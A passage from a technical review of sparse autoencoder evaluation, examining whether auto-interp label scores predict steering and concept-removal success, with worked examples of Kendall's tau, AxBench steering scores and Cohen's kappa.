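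The random SAE's auto-interp score of 0.694 is slightly below the 0.71 that a judge would score by answering "no" to every text. The RAVEL score drops below 0.5, which is what an intervention with no effect would get, probably because RAVEL doesn't add the reconstruction error back, so the damaged SAE corrupts the whole activation vector.

Chanin's random SAE did worse than the original on every test. But according to Chanin, *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) reports that baselines with random features match trained SAEs on auto-interp, sparse probing and causal editing. The two results needn't conflict if the random baselines differ, since a partly trained SAE could do much better than a fully random one. Together, though, they make it hard to accept a good score as evidence of a good SAE unless the paper also reports a random SAE's score.

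### Limits of the audit, and continued use of the scores

At N = 10 or 20, the evidence against TPP comes from noise and the artificial data, while the evidence against SCR comes from the BatchTopK training runs, the training-seed results and the perfect SAE. Both checkpoint experiments used one layer of one language model, Gemma-2-2B. The four long training runs had one seed each, so repeating them might change some of the smaller slopes. The artificial data include hierarchies and unequal frequencies, but real concepts may overlap in ways that SynthSAEBench doesn't reproduce.

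Some scores that the audit didn't reject may also be unreliable. Chanin couldn't test auto-interp or RAVEL against known concepts, because auto-interp needs real text and RAVEL needs a real language model. RAVEL's final score is the only intervention score he recommends, but the evidence for it is only that it is repeatable, rises with training and separates SAEs. He didn't test the unlearning score at all.

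The lead of Matryoshka SAEs in SAEBench's ranking is therefore more reliable than the differences among the other SAEs. The lead is large compared with the noise on SCR, and it also appears on RAVEL, sparse probing and absorption. SCR scores fall as SAEs get wider, but this trend is harder to interpret because it depends heavily on how many latents the test ablates.

The audit is easy to find, since Chanin's paper is in the 2026 listings of ICML, the conference that published SAEBench, but researchers have continued to report both scores. Later in 2026, Gupte, Cai and colleagues used them in *Representational Change Under Self-Consuming Training* without citing the audit. To test whether SAEs made for the original model would still work, they trained Pythia-160M and Gemma-2-2B for five generations, each time on text written by the previous generation, and compared the results with models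 trained on real text.

Gupte and colleagues relied mainly on sparse probing and treated SCR and TPP as supporting evidence, which is more cautious than ranking SAEs by them. After five generations, SCR on Pythia-160M was worse than in the control at most values of N, and fine-tuning the SAE didn't reliably restore it. TPP showed no clear pattern on either model and sometimes changed sign between generations. The lack of a pattern could mean the latents for different classes remained separate, but TPP is so noisy that it could have shown no pattern even if they hadn't.

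## Whether a good label predicts a successful intervention

Two earlier results cast doubt on whether a good label predicts a successful intervention. As the SAEs in SAEBench got wider, their auto-interp scores rose while most of their SCR scores fell. And when Chanin shuffled an SAE's decoder directions, its auto-interp score stayed at 0.790 but its SCR score dropped to zero. The shuffled SAE is artificial, though. Training fits each latent's encoder and decoder together, so in a normal SAE, a latent that activates on text about boats may usually also have a decoder direction that matters for boats.

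SAE designers want to know whether SAEs with better labels also allow better interventions, because auto-interp scores are easy to get. Someone who already has an SAE needs to know whether its best-labelled latents are the ones to intervene on. Someone removing a concept needs to know whether choosing latents by their labels works better than ranking them by a statistic. Most research on these questions concerns steering, where success means making a model write about a concept, and very little concerns removal.

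### SAEs with better labels steer slightly better

The usual test of steering comes from *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025). A chat model answers ten ordinary instructions while the researcher adds a multiple of a latent's decoder direction to its activations. A second language model then gives each answer 0, 1 or 2 for each of three things: whether it includes the concept named in the latent's label (C), whether it addresses the instruction (I) and whether it is fluent (F). The steering score is the harmonic mean of the three ratings:

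S = 3 / (1/C + 1/I + 1/F), or 0 if any rating is 0

An answer with ratings of 1, 2 and 2 scores 1.5. The lowest score above zero is 1, for ratings of 1, 1 and 1, so if a method averages 0.15, at most 15% of its answers were rated above zero on all three. Half of the instructions are used to choose the steering strength, and the other half are used to calculate the final score.

Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?*, used this score to test whether better labels go with better steering. They trained 90 SAEs, each with about 16,000 latents, on Gemma-2-2B, Gemma-2-9B and Alibaba's Qwen-2.5-3B. For each model, they combined five architectures (ReLU, Gated, TopK, BatchTopK and JumpReLU) with six levels of L0 from about 50 to 820. They then sampled 100 latents from each SAE and computed the average auto-interp score, as SAEBench defines it, and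 the average steering score.

To compare the two rankings of SAEs they used Kendall's tau, which is based on pairs. Here are four invented SAEs:

| SAE | Auto-interp score | Steering score |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.70 | 0.12 |
| B | 0.75 | 0.10 |
| C | 0.80 | 0.18 |
| D | 0.85 | 0.16 |

Four SAEs make six pairs. In four of those pairs, the SAE with the better labels also steers better. The exceptions are A with B and C with D. Tau is the number of pairs that agree minus the number that disagree, divided by the total, which gives (4 − 2) / 6 = 0.33. Tau is 1 if the two rankings are identical, −1 if one is the reverse of the other, and about 0 if they are unrelated.

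For the 90 real SAEs, tau was 0.298 (95% confidence interval 0.159 to 0.419). Ignoring ties, the SAE with the better auto-interp score was also better for steering in about 65% of pairs, compared with 50% by chance. The auto-interp score therefore helps somewhat in choosing an SAE for steering, but the higher-scoring SAE will often be the worse choice.

The link was stronger in sparse SAEs. The table gives tau among the 15 SAEs at each level of L0:

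| L0 (approximate) | 50 | 80 | 160 | 320 | 520 | 820 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tau | 0.54 | 0.35 | 0.18 | 0.18 | −0.22 | −0.05 |

With only 15 SAEs, unrelated rankings would give a tau between about −0.37 and 0.37 in 95% of cases, so only the value at an L0 of 50 is distinguishable from chance. The average of the six values is 0.165, just over half the overall figure. Part of the overall link therefore seems to come from differences in sparsity, because sparser SAEs tend to have both better labels and better steering scores. Tau also varied by architecture, and was between 0.32 and 0.42 for four of them but −0.20 for Gated SAEs.

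The judge checks for the concept named in the label, so a wrong label lowers the steering score even if the latent has a clean effect that a better label would have described. This alone would produce a positive tau. However, noise in both scores pulls tau towards zero. The average steering score before any selection of latents was only 0.13 to 0.17 depending on the model, so each SAE's score is based on a small number of successful answers.

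### What happens after selecting latents by their effect

Wang and colleagues suspected that the link was weak because many latents can't steer the model at all, so they selected latents by how much each one changes the model's next-token prediction. They ran the model on the words "From my experience," once normally and once with the latent amplified tenfold, and measured the change in −log p, where p is the probability of the most likely next token. If amplifying a latent raises p from 0.2 to 0.6, the change is 0.51 − 1.61 = −1.10. Latents with large changes in either direction are candidates for steering.

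This raised the average steering score from 0.133 to 0.328 on Gemma-2-2B, from 0.171 to 0.399 on Qwen-2.5-3B and from 0.142 to 0.289 on Gemma-2-9B. The gain is probably somewhat inflated, because Wang and colleagues tried several subsets of latents for each SAE, some very small, and kept the one with the best steering result. They also report an average improvement of 52.5% over the best earlier way of selecting latents. Their averages for the three models imply about 30%, so the larger figure may be an average of percentages for individual SAEs.

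They conclude that the correlation between label quality and steering vanishes once latents are selected this way, because tau fell to −0.069. But that tau compares auto-interp scores with the percentage by which selection improved each SAE's steering score, not with the steering scores after selection. Suppose an SAE with poor labels goes from 0.10 to 0.20 and one with good labels goes from 0.20 to 0.38. The SAE with good labels is still far ahead, but its gain of 90% is smaller than the other's 100%. If selection helped every SAE by roughly the same percentage, label quality would predict steering just as well as before but would be unrelated to the gain. The auto-interp scores are also averages over each whole SAE, so they don't measure the quality of the selected latents' labels.

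The tau of about 0.3 still holds, but it applies only to steering. A single latent with a suitable direction can be enough to steer a model, whereas zero-ablation works only if the chosen latents carry most of the concept. Wang and colleagues also ran SCR and RAVEL on their SAEs, but their rank correlations cover only steering. They report that auto-interp scores were highest in the sparsest SAEs, while SCR and RAVEL scores improved at moderate L0, which suggests that the link between labels and removal could be even weaker.

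### Latents that detect a concept and latents that produce it

AxBench, by Wu and colleagues, includes a direct test of whether single SAE latents that detect a concept well also make good steering directions. They took 500 concepts from Neuronpedia's labels for Gemma Scope SAEs, at two layers each of the chat versions of Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B. GPT-4o mini wrote texts containing each concept. The texts without it were ordinary answers from the Gemma models and some deliberately difficult texts in which GPT-4o mini used a word related to the concept in a different sense.

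The table shows average results for the SAEs and some competing methods. Detection is the probability that a method scores a random text with the concept higher than a random text without it, so 0.5 is chance.

| Method | Detection | Steering score (0 to 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| LoRA fine-tuning | – | 0.615 |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Difference in means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
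| SAE latent with the matching label | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| SAE latent that best detects the concept | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |

Prompting means instructing the model to include the concept. The difference in means is the average activation vector on texts with the concept minus the average on texts without it, and it needs only 144 example texts per concept. ReFT-r1, Wu and colleagues' own method, learns one direction for both detecting and producing the concept. SAEs did worse at steering than all of these methods, including the simple difference in means.

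The two SAE rows are the most useful for judging labels. The upper row uses the latent whose Neuronpedia label supplied the concept. Its detection score was only 0.695, so many of the labels describe their own latents poorly on new text. For the lower row, Wu and colleagues ignored the labels and chose the latent that best separated the example texts. Detection rose to 0.917, but steering got slightly worse. The linear probe shows this difference even more clearly, with nearly the best detection in the table and the worst steering. A direction that separates two groups of texts well isn't necessarily one that the rest of the model uses to write about the difference.

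Arad and colleagues explain results like these by distinguishing input latents, which respond to particular tokens, from output latents, which make particular tokens more likely. They score each latent on both. Multiplying its decoder direction by the model's output weights gives a list of the 20 tokens that the direction promotes most, a technique called the logit lens. The input score is the share of the latent's top activating tokens that are on this list. For the output score, they amplify the latent while the model reads "In my experience," and take the promoted token that now ranks highest. With r for its rank, V for the size of the vocabulary and p for its probability, they compute

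P = (1 − r/V) p

and subtract the value of P without the intervention. For any token with a reasonable chance of appearing, r/V is close to zero, so the output score is roughly the probability that amplification gives to the best promoted token.

The latent for "primary", which made the model repeat "school" when amplified, has an input score of 0.82 and an output score of 0.000005. Another latent, which promotes the word "hair", has an input score of zero and an output score of 0.81. Amplifying it by the right amount produced a coherent sentence about a girl with messy hair.

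Across 6,800 latents sampled from every layer of Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B, few had both a high input score and a high output score. Input scores were high in the early layers, output scores were high in roughly the last third, and neither was high in the middle. However, the input score doesn't measure label quality. A latent that activates on stories about rivalry and promotes the word "war" could have an accurate label and still get an input score of zero, because its activating tokens and promoted tokens differ. So Arad and colleagues' results show that the latents that activate on a word are usually not the ones that produce it, but they don't show that latents with good labels steer badly.

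Selecting latents by output score improves steering. On AxBench with Gemma-2-9B, keeping only latents with an output score of at least 0.1 raised the steering score from 0.293 to 0.546 at layer 20 (an 86% improvement) and from 0.387 to 0.470 at layer 31 (21%). Arad and colleagues describe a two- to threefold improvement, but they compare their filtered latents with Wu and colleagues' published scores of 0.191 and 0.140. Their own unfiltered latents already scored much higher than those, for reasons unrelated to the filter. The comparison with other methods also favors SAEs, because the filter drops concepts whose latents steer badly, while the published scores for LoRA and the other methods cover all 500 concepts.

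### Writing better labels

If a label based on a latent's inputs predicts the effect of steering poorly, one remedy is to base the label on the latent's outputs. Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues proposed this for latents like the one that activates on business news and makes the model write about war. A label based on the tokens that latent promotes would mention war. Arad and colleagues similarly treat a latent's logit-lens tokens as the description of what it does.

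The other remedy is to keep describing inputs, but more carefully, and here the evidence is more favorable to ordinary labels. In *Steering LLMs?*, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) labelled latents with the tags that users give their own posts on Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer sites. For each post, they computed the share of tokens on which a latent was active. If a high share reliably coincided with a tag such as "baseball", that tag became the latent's label. They kept the 50 best latent-tag matches for each site, and in their main experiments also required a minimum output score.

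They tested these latents on Gemma-2-9B, using Gemma Scope SAEs with about 131,000 latents. On several of the sites, latents with these labels steered about as well as LoRA fine-tuning had in AxBench, though not as well as prompting. Random latents with Neuronpedia labels did about as badly as Wu and colleagues had found, so the improvement doesn't come from an easier test.

Dropping the requirement for a minimum output score made little difference. This is surprising after AxBench, because the remaining procedure depends only on when a latent activates. Jørgensen and Hansen also used the Neuronpedia labels for both their selected latents and a random set. The selected latents still steered better, even without the output score. So latents that closely match a human category seem to steer better than the average latent, whichever label the judge is given.

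The two experiments selected latents very differently, which may explain why this result seems to contradict the one for latents that Wu and colleagues chose by detection. Wu and colleagues started from a concept and took the best detector available, however good or bad it was. Jørgensen and Hansen started from all possible matches and kept the best few dozen, for topics that at least 50 posts mention. Someone who needs to steer towards one particular concept is in Wu and colleagues' position. Jørgensen and Hansen's topics were also simpler than typical Neuronpedia labels, which made prompting work better too.

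They scored matches with a version of the F1 score that counts the rate of false positives about a thousand times as heavily as the rate of misses. Suppose one latent activates on half of all posts about baseball and on nothing else, and another activates on all of them and on 1% of other posts. The first scores 0.67 and the second 0.17. Preferring the first latent makes sense for steering, because its direction has to be about baseball and it doesn't matter how many posts it misses. For ablation it could be the wrong choice, since removing the first latent would leave the concept untouched in half of the baseball posts.

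*AxBench*'s judge model also adds uncertainty to all of these steering scores. Jørgensen and Hansen found several steered answers that clearly matched the label but got a concept rating of zero. In a small trial, Danish students rated some answers higher than the judge model did, although there was no clear sign that this favored one method over another.

### Predicting side effects without labels

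Steering with a latent can push the model towards the right concept and still have many side effects. In *Pre-Intervention Prediction of Sparse Autoencoder Steering Side Effects*, Duan (2026) tried to predict these side effects from statistics available before intervening. Duan took 300 latents from each of four models (GPT-2 small, Pythia-70M, Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B) and added each latent's direction to the activations at the last token of many texts.

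He measured the stability and collateral of the result. Stability is how similar the change in the model's output is across texts, calculated as the mean of |cos(l_i, l̄)|, where l_i is the change in the logits on text i and l̄ is the average change. Collateral is the number of latents in a later layer that change by more than 0.05, divided by the size of the effect on the output. A latent steers cleanly if its stability is high and its collateral is low.

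The predictors included how close a latent's decoder direction is to those of other latents, how often the latent activates together with others, and how strongly its direction directly affects the output. A simple regression on these predicted how many later latents would change. The rank correlation between predicted and actual numbers was 0.56 for GPT-2 small, 0.61 for Pythia, 0.38 for Gemma and 0.63 for Llama. The most informative predictor in GPT-2 small was how close the decoder directions are to each other, while in Pythia and Llama it was the strength of the direct effect on the output.

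Duan then used the predictions to pick latents that should steer cleanly and compared them on new texts with latents that shouldn't. The predicted-clean latents did better on both stability and collateral only in GPT-2 small. In Pythia they were more stable but had no clear advantage in collateral. In Llama they had about a quarter less collateral but weren't clearly more stable, and in Gemma the only benefit was a 4% reduction in collateral.

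None of Duan's predictors is a label or an auto-interp score, and he didn't compare them with either. His results show that a latent's geometry and activations partly predict whether it is safe to steer with, but an auto-interp score might have predicted the same side effects better or worse. Stability also doesn't measure whether a latent's effect matches its label, so a latent labelled "boats" would count as stable if it reliably made the model write about tax.

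*Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) reports that choosing the latents whose activations correlate best with a behavior is not the best way to steer towards it. Latents whose directions resemble that of a probe for the behavior tend to work about as well as the top-ranked ones, which fits the idea that a concept is often split over several latents. Arad and colleagues found that output latents are concentrated in late layers, but a late latent with a clear effect on the output may still need very strong steering. *Look Before You Steer* (2026), which predicts from geometry how hard a latent is to steer with, reports that in a model with 9 billion parameters, 46% of the selected latents at layer 36 failed to respond at the greatest strength tested, compared with only 2.7% at layer 20.

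### Does reading labels improve the choice?

For concept removal, the closest thing to a test of interpreting latents is the language-model filter in Karvonen and colleagues' 2024 study of SCR and TPP. Claude 3.5 Sonnet rated how strongly each latent relates to a concept, based on the texts that activate it and the tokens it promotes. Karvonen and colleagues note that this requirement is easier to meet than the usual one, because a latent passes if it is relevant to the concept, even if no short label would predict its activations.

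To check Claude's judgement, they rated 60 examples by hand and computed Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Karvonen and colleagues report a kappa of 0.44 between human and Claude judgments of which latents are related to gender, and 0.58 for profession. Kappa measures agreement beyond what chance would produce. For example, if a person and Claude each called 20% of latents related to gender and decided independently, they would agree on 0.2 × 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.8 = 68% of latents. If they actually agreed on 82%, kappa would be (0.82 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68), or 0.44. Karvonen and colleagues consider anything above 0.4 reasonable, but their figures are probably a little too high, because they rewrote Claude's instructions after looking at the examples where it disagreed with them.

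Claude's typical mistake was to rate a latent as unrelated to a concept when it was related. In SCR, Claude therefore rates some latents about profession as irrelevant, and the procedure ablates them, which makes the classifier worse at its actual task. In TPP, the procedure leaves some latents about the target class in place, so the removal is less complete.

The correlations between scores with and without the filter, 0.81 for SCR and 0.88 for TPP, show that the filter changes the order of the SAEs fairly little, but they don't show that labels predict success. Suppose three SAEs score 0.20, 0.30 and 0.40 without the filter. The correlation is 1 whether the filter raises every score by 0.10 or lowers every score by 0.10. Testing whether the filter helps would require comparing the scores themselves, with the same number of latents ablated each time.

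When Karvonen and colleagues chose latents with a gender probe and no language model, Claude judged most of those latents interpretable, especially in SAEs with an L0 between 20 and 100. Latents that strongly affect a gender probe therefore tend to look as though they are about gender. Someone who chooses latents by their labels assumes the converse, that latents which look as though they are about gender strongly affect the probe, and this doesn't follow. The filter was useful in one case, the untrained SAE that scored relatively well on TPP, because no reader would have accepted the latents responsible for that score.

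The version of SCR that Karvonen and colleagues use in SAEBench doesn't use the latents' labels. Replacing every label on Neuronpedia with a random phrase would leave each SAE's SCR and TPP scores unchanged. These scores therefore can't show whether a latent's label is correct.

Labels let a person choose latents without any data on the spurious cue, an advantage that none of these scores capture. In the SHIFT experiment, people who read the latents did at least as well as a ranking that used gender labels, which those people didn't have. Muhamed and colleagues searched Neuronpedia for "Biology" and, without using a forget set, found latents good enough to detect hazardous questions. Labels worked well in both cases, but gender and biology are easy concepts to recognise.

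### Labels and removal

Auto-interp scores are likely to be a poor guide to ablation because the test rarely detects when a latent misses part of its concept. Suppose latent 512, "parts of sailing boats", activates on only half of all texts about sailing, as can happen with feature absorption. The four activating sequences in its test are all about sailing, so the judge gets them right. The texts about sailing that the latent misses could appear only among the ten random sequences. If one text in a thousand is about sailing, there is about a 1% chance that any of the ten is. The latent will therefore almost always get the same score as one that activates on every text about sailing, but ablating it leaves half of the concept in place.

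An ordinary label describes when a latent is active, and an output-based label describes what adding its direction does. Someone planning an ablation needs both, and also needs to know whether other latents carry the same information, which neither label shows. Latent #9163 had a clear label and responded strongly to the right topic, but zero-ablating it changed nothing on the question Farrell and colleagues examined.

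No published study seems to have measured directly whether latents with higher auto-interp scores are better for ablation or unlearning. The nearest evidence comes from Gur-Arieh, Suslik and colleagues, who tested their weight-editing method, PISCES. The better a concept's latents matched it, the less accuracy tended to remain after erasure (correlation −0.72). This is the most encouraging result for labels in any test of removal. They measured how well a hand-checked set of latents fit each concept, which is closer to what ablation requires than an auto-interp score is. But PISCES sets latents to negative values instead of zero. The test also covered only 11 concepts, so the 95% confidence interval for the correlation is wide, from about −0.2 to −0.9 by a standard approximation, and the true relationship could be anything from weak to very strong.
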